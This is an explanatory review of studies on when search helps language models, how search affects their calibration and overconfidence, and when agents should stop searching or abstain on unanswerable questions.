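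Qian and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether retrieval would help, hurt or make no difference, using the model's uncertainty, the search scores, and the lengths of the question and draft answer. They compared it on HotpotQA with a much simpler rule based on the least certain word in the draft answer, letting each method choose half of the questions for retrieval. The models answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with either method, compared with 27.9% when the half was chosen at random and 45.9% if it had been chosen perfectly. Both methods therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between random and perfect choice. All the models in this study had 2 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might give better signals.

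The gain from a search is also hard to judge after the results come back. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied two 7-billion-parameter systems trained to search several times before answering. After each search, they made the system stop and give its best answer, so they could measure the answer's quality and how much it had changed since the previous search.

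Most searches changed nothing. A typical question had only one search that made a substantial difference, often an early one, and some searches made the answer worse. The researchers then tried to predict the quality of the current answer, and how the search had changed it, from the queries, the retrieved text and the system's reasoning. For the first system, Search-R1, the best predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with quality but only 0.31 with the change. For the second, R1-Searcher, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.32. These predictions were made after the search, which is easier than predicting beforehand whether a search will help.

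The predictions were still good enough to save some searches. Search-R1 reduced its average number of searches from 3.21 to 2.86 by stopping when the predicted quality was high or when the predictions suggested that progress had stalled. It kept 97.6% of its original answer quality. Tian and colleagues found that the system's confidence in its current answer was helpful with Search-R1, where its correlation with quality was about 0.35, but nearly useless with R1-Searcher, where the correlation was about 0.1.

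### Measuring the gain with repeated runs

If a model answers a question once with search and once without, the apparent gain from searching can only be 1, 0 or −1. That result is partly luck, because the model might have answered differently on another try. To separate luck from a real effect, Ning and colleagues built SearchHorizonBench from 45,632 runs on 3,168 questions.

The main test used 1,632 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. A DeepSeek model answered each question four times without search and four times when allowed up to three searches. Repeating a query returned the same stored results, so differences between runs came from the model, not changes on the web. Before any of these runs, the model forecast its chance of success with and without search.

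Even four runs of each kind give a noisy estimate. If we square the observed gains to measure how much they vary, the noise makes the variation look too large. Ning and colleagues correct for this by comparing only separate runs:

estimated squared gain = A + B − 2 × (success rate with search) × (success rate without search)

A is the share of pairs of search runs in which both are right, and B is the same share for runs without search. For example, the model answered the earlier question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace correctly in all four runs with search and in one of the four without it. A is 1, and B is 0 because no two runs without search were both right. The estimate is 1 + 0 − 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5, whereas squaring the observed gain of 0.75 would give 0.56.

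Across all the questions, this method gives a mean gain of 5.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. The effect of searching therefore differs a lot between questions, even after removing random variation between runs.

The forecasts hardly captured any of this variation. The Brier score can hide such a failure because, as explained earlier, it counts only a quarter of the squared error in the gain. To see where the quarter comes from, call the errors in the two forecasts e₁ (without search) and e₂ (with search). We can rewrite the average of their squares as

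(e₁² + e₂²) / 2 = ((e₁ + e₂) / 2)² + ((e₂ − e₁) / 2)²

The first term on the right comes from the overall level of success and the second from the gain.

The quarter matters a great deal here. The recalibrated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.180, and errors in the gain contributed only about 0.011 of that. A forecaster could learn to predict every gain perfectly and its score would improve only to 0.168. Ning and colleagues therefore also report how much of the variation in gains each method explains:

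| Prediction method | Brier score | Variation in gains explained |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own forecasts | 0.237 | −68.6% |
| The same average for every question | 0.215 | −0.5% |
| The model's forecasts, recalibrated | 0.180 | −0.2% |
| The average for each type of question | 0.184 | 0.7% |
| Dataset, question type and number of facts to combine | 0.185 | 1.5% |

A negative percentage means the method did worse than predicting the true average gain for every question. The model's own forecasts did much worse. Recalibrating them with results from 120 other questions improved the Brier score over a single average, but most of that improvement could have come from knowing only the type of question.

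More data didn't help much. Ning and colleagues trained several simple predictors on up to 1,100 questions answered by the same model with the same search engine. The best predictor explained 0.7% of the variation, with a 95% interval from −1.8% to 3.1%.

These results don't show that gains are unpredictable in general. Most of the runs and forecasts came from DeepSeek models, with a small Qwen model as a check. The models could reason when answering but had reasoning turned off when forecasting, which may be a serious handicap when they have to imagine what a search would find. The trained predictors used the forecasts, simple features or the text of the question, but not the model's activations. The hardest type of question, which requires combining four facts, had only 32 examples but counted for a fifth of the overall result.

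### How much of the hindsight advantage is luck?

A hindsight chooser, which picks after one run of each kind has been graded, benefits from luck as well as from real differences between searching and not searching. Suppose searching raised the chance of a right answer from 66% to 72% on every question, close to the averages in SearchHorizonBench. The best policy would be to search every time and get 72% right. The hindsight chooser would fail only when both runs were wrong, so it would score 1 − 0.34 × 0.28, or about 90%, and its 18-point lead would be entirely due to luck.

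Real questions leave less room for luck, since a model gets some right every time and others wrong every time. Ning and colleagues' repeated runs provide a fairer test. They used two runs with search and two without to choose whether to search, then scored that choice on the other two runs of each kind. Without counting token use, choosing this way scored 0.36 points below always searching, with a 95% interval from 1.42 points below to 0.55 above. The advantage of choosing disappeared when luck in the runs used to choose could no longer raise the score.

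Some of the advantage could still be real. Two runs are a poor guide to a probability, and a chooser that knew the true k and s for each question might do better. Its lead over always searching would be

(average size of the gain, ignoring its sign − average gain) / 2

Given the mean and spread of the gains, the first average can be at most 22.1 points, so the lead could be between 0 and (22.1 − 5.7) / 2 = 8.2 points.

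GPT-5.5's hindsight score of 0.94 is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues ran the model with some randomness in its word choice. Two paragraphs about the same name would therefore differ even without search. A good control would have the model write two paragraphs from memory and keep the better one. If that also scored well above 0.85, much of the apparent benefit of choosing when to search would come from having two attempts. The six open models ran without this randomness, so a second attempt would probably change less.

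The same caution applies to the perfect chooser in Qian and colleagues' experiment. It shows the best choice in hindsight for one particular pair of answers, and a predictor can't be expected to anticipate every chance variation in how a model reads a page.

### A useful signal can cost too much

Predicting the gain from a search can be useful even if it never improves accuracy, because it can avoid searches that achieve nothing. In Ning and colleagues' main test, runs with search used about 6,500 more tokens than runs without it, which costs 0.65 cents at their example price of $1 per million tokens. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, as before, a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

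At this price, the chooser with two runs of each kind beat always searching by the equivalent of 2.5 right answers per 100 questions. Almost all of that came from knowing which questions had a large gain. Knowing only which searches would use more tokens was worth 0.7, with an interval that included zero. But the calculation leaves out the four runs used to make each choice, which would have to be counted in practice.

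Ning and colleagues also tested a signal that a real system could use. The model answers twice without search. If the two answers agree, the system answers from memory, and otherwise it searches. The answers agreed 65% of the time. This is how the rule compared with always searching, with everything converted into right answers per 100 questions:

| Effect of checking for agreement | Average per question | Value |
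|---|---|---|
| Fewer searches | 3,451 tokens saved | +1.73 |
| Two extra answers | 2,210 tokens spent | −1.11 |
| Lower accuracy | 1.87 points lost | −1.87 |
| Total | | −1.25 |

The check used fewer tokens overall, but the reduction was too small to make up for the correct answers it lost. Even if the two extra answers had used no tokens, the overall result would have been slightly worse.

The signal did contain useful information. From these figures, we can calculate that searching would have added about 2.9 points on questions where the answers agreed, compared with about 11 points where they disagreed. But the searches the rule skipped would also have used fewer tokens than average, about 5,300 extra each, so a gain of only 2.7 points would have justified them. The rule was therefore mostly skipping searches that were just about worth making.

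The test also generated a new answer after the first two agreed. A real system could reuse one of those two, which would save roughly 700 tokens per question and reduce the loss to about 0.9. Higher token prices wouldn't make the rule worthwhile either. It starts to beat always searching when tokens cost about three times as much, but at that price never searching is better still.

Another rule generated no extra answers and instead used a small text model to predict from the question how much a search would help. It saved about 2,500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 69.1%, which was still a net loss of 1.3 right answers per 100 questions.

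## Does access to search make models overconfident?

A search can change both a model's answer and its stated confidence. Some rise in confidence is appropriate, because a model that has just read the right page has better grounds for its answer. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, and two common ways of measuring this can give opposite results.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly from memory and says it is 80% sure every time. With search, it gets 70 right and says it is 95% sure. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 25, so the model is better calibrated, but it now states its wrong answers with 95% confidence instead of 80%.

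### Search tools and code tools

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was in its wrong answers. They gave it factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a tool that runs Python code. The model answered first without the tool, then with instructions for using it, and finally after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. They compared confidence only on questions that the model got wrong all three times. The table gives accuracy on all questions, with mean confidence on those wrong answers in brackets. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, most of them easier for the model than AIME.

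| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% (0.879) | 34.3% (0.901) | 43.1% (0.948) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% (0.859) | 22.4% (0.911) | 27.4% (0.967) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% (0.968) | 4.4% (0.915) | 18.2% (0.868) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% (0.968) | 5.8% (0.904) | 19.8% (0.879) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% (0.971) | 48.6% (0.913) | 77.0% (0.890) |

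Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. But search was tested on factual questions and code on mathematics, so the difference could partly come from how the model rates itself on each subject. Its confidence in wrong mathematics answers also started at about 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise.

Search training probably improved calibration on Natural Questions, although Xuan and colleagues describe the search results as a marked deterioration. If the model without search was as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence was about 72 points above its accuracy. After search training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528, or about 53 points. On HotpotQA, the same calculation shows calibration getting slightly worse, from about 67 points to 70. Search training made the model's errors less common,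 though more misleading when they occurred.

More worryingly, the trained model's confidence hardly varied with difficulty. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 96% confidence on Natural Questions, where it got 43% right, and 97% on HotpotQA, where it got only 27% right.

### Why a search might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues argue that search makes models overconfident because it rarely signals that an answer is wrong. Faulty code often crashes or prints an error message, which gives the model a reason for doubt, but a search engine returns pages for almost any query, whether or not they contain the answer. The pages often repeat words from the question, which a model can mistake for support. The researchers also suggest that a model becomes more confident because it treats the search itself as due diligence.

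They didn't test this explanation directly. Giving the model the same pages without letting it search would separate the effect of searching from the effect of reading. *NOVA* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about reading. It compares models given only a passage that contains the right answer with models given that passage plus others that are irrelevant or only loosely relevant. The extra passages raised average stated confidence, although they gave no further support for the answer.

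In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence after each search and again after answering. In all four models without calibration training, the last rating before the answer was better calibrated (lower ECE) than the rating after it, even though the model had read the same pages both times.

For wrong answers, the researchers then replaced the model's activations at a single position with the average from right answers. This raised the expected final rating, a single digit, by up to 0.36 when done at the end of the earlier rating, but by at most 0.07 when done at the end of the answer. The final rating therefore seems to depend more on how good the evidence looked than on the answer the model took from it. A simpler possibility is that the model tends to repeat a number it has already written.

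### Rewarding honest confidence

When only right answers earn a reward, a model loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Xuan and colleagues therefore trained search models to state a confidence, q, between 0 and 1, and made the reward depend on it:

- for a right answer, 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂q²

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong answer never earns more than 0, so the researchers call it the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR).

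If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

With β₁ = β₂, this simplifies to q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. If β₂ is twice β₁, the model does best by stating 33% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct.

An earlier method, RLCR, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error in the confidence. This also rewards honesty, but it adds little reward for improving on hard questions. An honest model with probability p of answering correctly earns p² on average, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under MSCR with β₁ = β₂ = β, it earns p + βp² on average, so the same improvement adds more than 0.1.

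The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on Natural Questions but not on SimpleQA Verified, a checked set of 1,000 hard factual questions.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
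| RLCR, confidence counts a third as much | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

RLCR gave by far the best calibration but halved accuracy on Natural Questions. A model that gets most questions wrong can still be very well calibrated if it reports low confidence in those answers. MSCR improved calibration while slightly raising accuracy, and its benefits carried over to the new questions. Models trained with MSCR on a fixed copy of Wikipedia were also better calibrated when they used live web results, with little change in accuracy.

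MSCR also improved calibration when models used a code tool, but not enough to make their confidence trustworthy on hard problems. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024. Although models are less overconfident with a code tool than without one, a lot of overconfidence evidently remains.

The models may also have learned to sort answers into rough groups rather than to give graded probabilities. If a model only states 0% or 100%, its ECE and Brier score are equal, because each answer it rates wrongly adds the same amount to both. After MSCR training, the 3-billion-parameter model's two scores were both 0.303 on Natural Questions, and were 0.192 and 0.191 on SimpleQA Verified. This suggests that it mostly sorted its answers into "sure" and "not sure".

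Xu and colleagues tested both rewards again on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaging over eight sets of questions, and got a different ranking.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 37.0% | 0.518 |
| The same, with a statistical correction afterwards | 37.0% | 0.151 |
| MSCR | 33.5% | 0.300 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 |

This time MSCR reduced accuracy and RLCR barely did. The two studies started from different versions of the model, which may explain the reversal. In both, rewarding calibration greatly reduced ECE, but the reward that did so with the least loss of accuracy differed.

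In DualStake, Xu and colleagues' own method, the model bets its stated confidence on its answer, once before answering and once after. It gains that amount if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong, with stakes below 0.1 counted as 0.1 and stakes above 0.9 counted as 0.9. If an answer can only be right or wrong, and p is its chance of being right, the average payoff is (2p − 1) × the stake. The model therefore does best by stating a confidence of at least 0.9 whenever p is above 0.5, even for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

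DualStake rewards a model for separating likely answers from unlikely ones, not for stating exact probabilities. It raised the AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712. The statistical correction had the lowest ECE in the table, but its AUROC was only 0.538, so it lowered the stated confidence without making it much more informative.

### Calibration figures that don't fit

All these models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; revised August 2026) tested four commercial models with their developers' own search tools. One of its question sets has 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended. Each model answered them with search off and with up to two searches allowed, and stated its confidence each time. Kale reports that search raised accuracy but made all four models "systematically overconfident".

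| Model | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | ECE, search off | ECE, search on | Brier score, search on | 1 − accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.132 |

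Overconfidence alone can't explain the reported calibration errors (ECE). GPT-5 got 90.7% of the questions right with search, so even if it had claimed 100% confidence every time, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 9.3 points. Its reported ECE is 17 points. The other three models' ECEs also exceed the limits set by their accuracy, although for Haiku the difference is small enough to come from rounding.

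The Brier scores are further off. Wrong answers can contribute at most 0.093 to GPT-5's score, so at least 0.197 of the reported 0.29 would have to come from right answers. That would require GPT-5 to have given its right answers about 53% confidence, which is severe *under*confidence. Sonnet's score would require about 43%.

One possible explanation is that Kale calculated calibration only for questions on which the model searched, where accuracy was lower. According to his published counts, GPT-5 answered 80% of those questions correctly. At that accuracy, overconfidence could produce an ECE of 0.17, but still not a Brier score of 0.29.

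The counts conflict with the accuracy figures for the two larger models. Of the questions GPT-5 searched for, the counts show 418 that it got wrong with search off, but an accuracy of 75.5% on 783 questions allows only 192 wrong answers in total. For Sonnet, the counts show 372 wrong answers where there should be at most 211. GPT-5 mini has a smaller mismatch, with 143 wrong answers after searching when its accuracy allows at most 121. Only Haiku's counts are consistent with its accuracy.

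The calibration results are therefore unusable unless someone recalculates them from the original answers. Haiku's rise in accuracy from 41.4% to 74.7% is better supported because its counts match the accuracy figures.

Kale's second set of questions is more informative about the searches themselves. It has 288 questions about facts that changed after training, such as who currently leads an organization. The four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them, which matches the published counts for each model. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong. Overall, they answered only 60.8% to 71.4% of the questions correctly, although the answers were easy to find. When Kale gave the same models a summary of the top two Google results instead, they got 85.3% to 90.9% right.

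Two annotators read a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search and looked for the earliest mistake. Poor queries accounted for 39% to 45% of the failures on these questions, poor sources for 40% to 48%, and misreading good evidence for 11% to 16%. (These ranges leave out GPT-5, whose three published percentages add up to 106.8%.) In one example from the older facts, a model asked to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016 searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later one.

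If this pattern is typical, it fits Xuan and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence quite well. A model that reads an unsuitable page correctly gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### Too confident, but in the right order

The idea that search makes models overconfident comes partly from BrowseComp, a benchmark that Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. Giving GPT-4o a browsing tool raised its accuracy from 0.6% to 1.9% and its calibration error from 69% to 82%. Deep Research, an OpenAI product trained for long searches, answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 91%.

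The 91% error reported for Deep Research has the same problem as Kale's figure. The system's accuracy was 51.5%, so overconfidence can produce an error of at most 48.5%. To reach 91%, the system would have to give high confidence to its wrong answers and low confidence to its right ones. But the researchers also found that choosing the most confident of many attempts improved its accuracy more than taking a vote, which would be impossible if its confidence were reversed in this way.

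The same product had a very different result on *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese version of the benchmark. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) found that Deep Research got 42.9% right with a calibration error of only 9%. They still concluded that search makes calibration worse, because DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% when it could search.

But R1's accuracy also fell with search, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell too, from about 82% to 73%, but by less than its accuracy. DeepSeek's standard mode, which presumably used the company's V3 model, had a calibration error of 66% with search, lower than V3's 72% without it.

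The grading in these benchmarks can also exaggerate overconfidence. The grading model's instructions, which Zhou and colleagues reprint, are to record a confidence of 100% when an answer doesn't state any, so a model that omits the number is graded as if it were certain.

Calibration remained poor in newer models, but it varied a lot between models with the same search engine, so search alone evidently doesn't determine how overconfident a model will be. *K-BrowseComp* by Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) is a set of 300 difficult questions about Korea. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 30.0% of them right with a calibration error of 17.7%, while GPT-5.4 mini got 30.7% right with an error of 37.9%. GPT-5.5 got the most right (45.7%), with an error of 31.9%.

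Overconfident scores can still rank answers well, as in the earlier example of the inflated model. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp. When the models stated 90–94% confidence, they were right at most 53% of the time. But they were almost never right when they stated less than 70% confidence, and when they stated more than 95%, they were right at more than twice their overall rate.

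The researchers used this pattern to decide when a model should try again:

1. The model searches, answers and states its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise the model starts again, up to ten times.
4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the most confident answer.

The threshold is the lowest confidence above which accuracy on 500 questions from another dataset was a given percentage better than average. Setting it this way avoids treating the stated confidence as a real probability.

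On one BrowseComp question, the model had to name a short film about a bullied high school student. After 71 steps, its first attempt produced the answer *Dead Kids* with 82% confidence, even though the model had written in its reasoning that this was a feature film. Because 82% was below the threshold, the model started again and found the right answer, *Lipstick*, with 96% confidence.

| Method on BrowseComp | GPT-OSS-120B: accuracy | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: accuracy | Attempts |
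|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Retry when confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |
| Retry, ruling out earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |

The method used far fewer attempts than voting and got more answers right. It worked less well for DeepSeek on the Chinese questions, where voting got 59.9% right and the version that ruled out earlier answers got 54.3%. Telling a model to avoid an answer does harm when the answer was right but the model was unsure. Ou and colleagues note that passing on a summary of the earlier attempt can make the model overconfident in a wrong answer.

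*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 544 even harder questions. Calibration errors ranged from 31% to 76% across 11 models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose error was 48%, got 9.3% of the questions right with one attempt. Choosing its most confident answer from 16 attempts raised this to 24.6%. At least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of the questions, so the most confident answer was right on almost two thirds of the questions where any attempt was.

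### Evidence that search can help

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, came to the opposite conclusion about search. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change label many findings in their reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the label from 300 of these findings and asked models to guess it. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% correctly without search and 89.3% with it.

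This tests whether a model can work out how confident experts are, not whether it knows when its own answers are wrong. The reports are also public and print the label directly after the statement, so the model may have just found the answer. The result shows that search is good for finding other people's confidence, which could still be useful because a model that reports what experts think of a claim doesn't have to rely on its own impression of the evidence.

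Forecasting is a better test because nobody can look up the answer in advance. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models for probabilities on 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections and economic figures. The models made forecasts at five points before each question was settled, with and without search, and could see only pages from before the date of the forecast. The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

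skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the market, and a negative score means it did worse. Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59. If search generally made models so overconfident that their probabilities became less useful, most of these scores should have fallen.

However, search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped every model on economic questions but hurt seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, scoring −0.005, but its score fell to −0.484 with search. The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, so these results don't show whether search made GPT-5.2 overconfident or simply misled it.

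### People who search

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked one group to look up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and another to answer without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although their searches had taught them nothing about the new topics.

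Nine experiments ruled out several simple reasons for the effect. It remained when the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when the search found no answer. It also appeared when people chose a brain scan to represent their own brain activity while answering. This made it less likely that they were counting the internet as part of what they knew.

Adrian Ward's *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021) tested whether people act on this belief. Some participants answered general knowledge questions with Google and others from memory. Those who had used Google then predicted higher scores for themselves on a second test without the internet, although they had no good reason to. In another experiment, Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to say they had already known what they looked up. Slowing the search results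 removed the inflated confidence, perhaps because the wait reminded people that the answers weren't their own.

Later work supports the basic effect but also shows that it depends on when people judge themselves. Eliseev and Marsh replicated it in 2023, finding that people who searched for explanations rated themselves above people who only read them. But in a 2015 study by Ferguson, McLean and Risko, people who had internet access while answering general knowledge questions felt they knew less. They were less willing to answer from memory, and more accurate when they did. People seem to be cautious about a question when they can look it up, but confident about what they could do without a search engine when they have just used one.

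The studies of models measure confidence in answers produced with search. If a model gives 95% confidence after a search, that figure applies to the answer it produced using the results, not to whether it could have answered from memory. In the human studies, people rate their unaided ability, which corresponds to k, the chance of a right answer without search. A model could be overconfident in its searched answers and still estimate k well, or the reverse.

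The closest parallel to Fisher and colleagues' work is Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that searching raises confidence regardless of what the search finds. Fisher and colleagues controlled for this by having some participants read the same material without searching. The model studies described here had no such control. Researchers could make a direct comparison by having a model search for the answers to one set of questions, then turning search off and asking it to predict how many new questions it could answer alone. A second copy of the model would make the same prediction after reading the same pages without searching for them.

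Even if the first copy gave higher predictions, the cause might not be the same as in people. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the effect would have to come from the searches still visible in its text, and should disappear in a new conversation. But reinforcement learning does change the weights, so a model that learned to search by being rewarded for right answers might overestimate its memory even in a conversation where it hasn't searched.

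## Do agents notice when searching has failed?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and chooses which tools to use. When a search doesn't return the answer, the agent can search again, answer from memory, ask someone or give up. If it has searched the same source several times without success, it should treat this as evidence that the answer isn't there.

### What a failed search should teach

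Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for how suspicious it should be. They study agents that lack some detail of a task, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The agent can look for the detail in old records or interrupt the manager to ask. Let p be the chance that the records contain the detail at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After n failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

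q(n) = pα(1 − α)ⁿ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that the detail exists, the first n searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first n searches all fail, either because the detail doesn't exist or because they missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls quickly as n grows.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is there to find | Chance that the next search succeeds |
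|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

This gives a stopping rule. If a right answer is worth 20 cents and a search costs 1 cent, as before, a search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.05. The agent should therefore stop after four failures if its only alternative is to say "I don't know". If it could give a half-remembered answer instead, it has less to gain from searching and should stop sooner. Wang and colleagues also prove that in their model there is always some number of failures after which searching again is pointless.

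How much an agent can learn from a failed search depends on α, the chance that a search finds the answer when it is available. If α is 1, a single failure shows that the answer isn't available. If α is 0.1, three failures lower the chance that the next search succeeds only from 0.060 to 0.052, because such a poor searcher would probably have failed even if the answer were available.

The formula also assumes that every search is a fresh attempt, that the agent always recognizes a success, and that whatever it accepts as a success is correct. These assumptions are unsafe on the web, where a reworded query can return the same pages and a page can appear to contain the answer when it doesn't.

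### Questions that no search can answer

If a question has no answer, p is 0 and every search is wasted. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tests this case with 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable because the answer is unknowable ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), the premise is false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or the question is too vague ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers paired these with answerable questions of similar length and subject.

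Nine models answered every question without search, then again with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. The right response to an unanswerable question was to abstain, which could mean admitting ignorance, pointing out the problem with the question or asking what the user meant.

| Model | Answerable, right without search | Answerable, right with search | Unanswerable, abstained without search | Unanswerable, abstained with search |
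|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Average without Hermes3-3B | 58.0% | 70.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Search helped on the answerable questions but made models abstain less on the unanswerable ones. The paper's summary gives the changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes, not percentage points. More than half of the drop in abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a very small model. Among the other eight models, abstention fell by 2.5 points on average. Seven of those eight abstained less with search, so the effect is probably real, but it is small given that models already answered about half of the unanswerable questions without search. They abstained least on the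 vague ones, 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

Models may answer unanswerable questions partly because people mostly write about what is known. A language model sorted the retrieved pages into those that supported some answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. For the unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of pages indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 16–20% of the time when every page supported an answer and 89–99% of the time when none did. Some of that difference could come from the questions, since those with pages explaining why they have no answer may be famous puzzles that a model would decline to answer anyway.

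The researchers then added ten artificial pages per question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. This raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked the pages too low. Showing the models examples of good abstention in the prompt raised it more, from 50.2% to 63.4% across six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points.

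As the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and peaked at about seven, while it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. They also measured the resources used per correct response, counting each generated token as 1, each token read as 0.25 and each search as 500. Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks averaged 38,900.

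The paper also reports tests of conversations of up to nine turns, though only with GPT-4o-mini, in which the last question stayed the same and the earlier ones varied. As the conversations got longer, abstention fell if the earlier questions were answerable or mixed, but held steady or rose slightly if they were all unanswerable. The paper describes this as a snowball effect in which the model carries its search habits forward. But the cost rose in all three kinds of conversation, and abstention fell only when the model had been giving answers. The model may have picked up a habit of answering more than a habit of searching.

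### Pages that are relevant but don't help

Researchers at Google had earlier found a similar problem with answerable questions. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of retrieved pages sufficient if a reader could give a definite, plausible answer from them. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A page that explains the error is highly relevant but insufficient, because it never mentions the expected answer, CERN.

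Judging whether the pages contained enough information to answer a question turned out to be fairly easy. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Acting on that judgment was harder, and when the pages were insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a small open model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no pages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones.

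The questions with insufficient pages may have been harder, but that can't explain most of the rise. On MuSiQue, for example, 55.4% of questions had insufficient pages. Even if an overall error rate of 10.2% came entirely from those questions, only 18% of them would have been answered wrongly. Irrelevant text seems to have turned many cases of "I don't know" into wrong answers.

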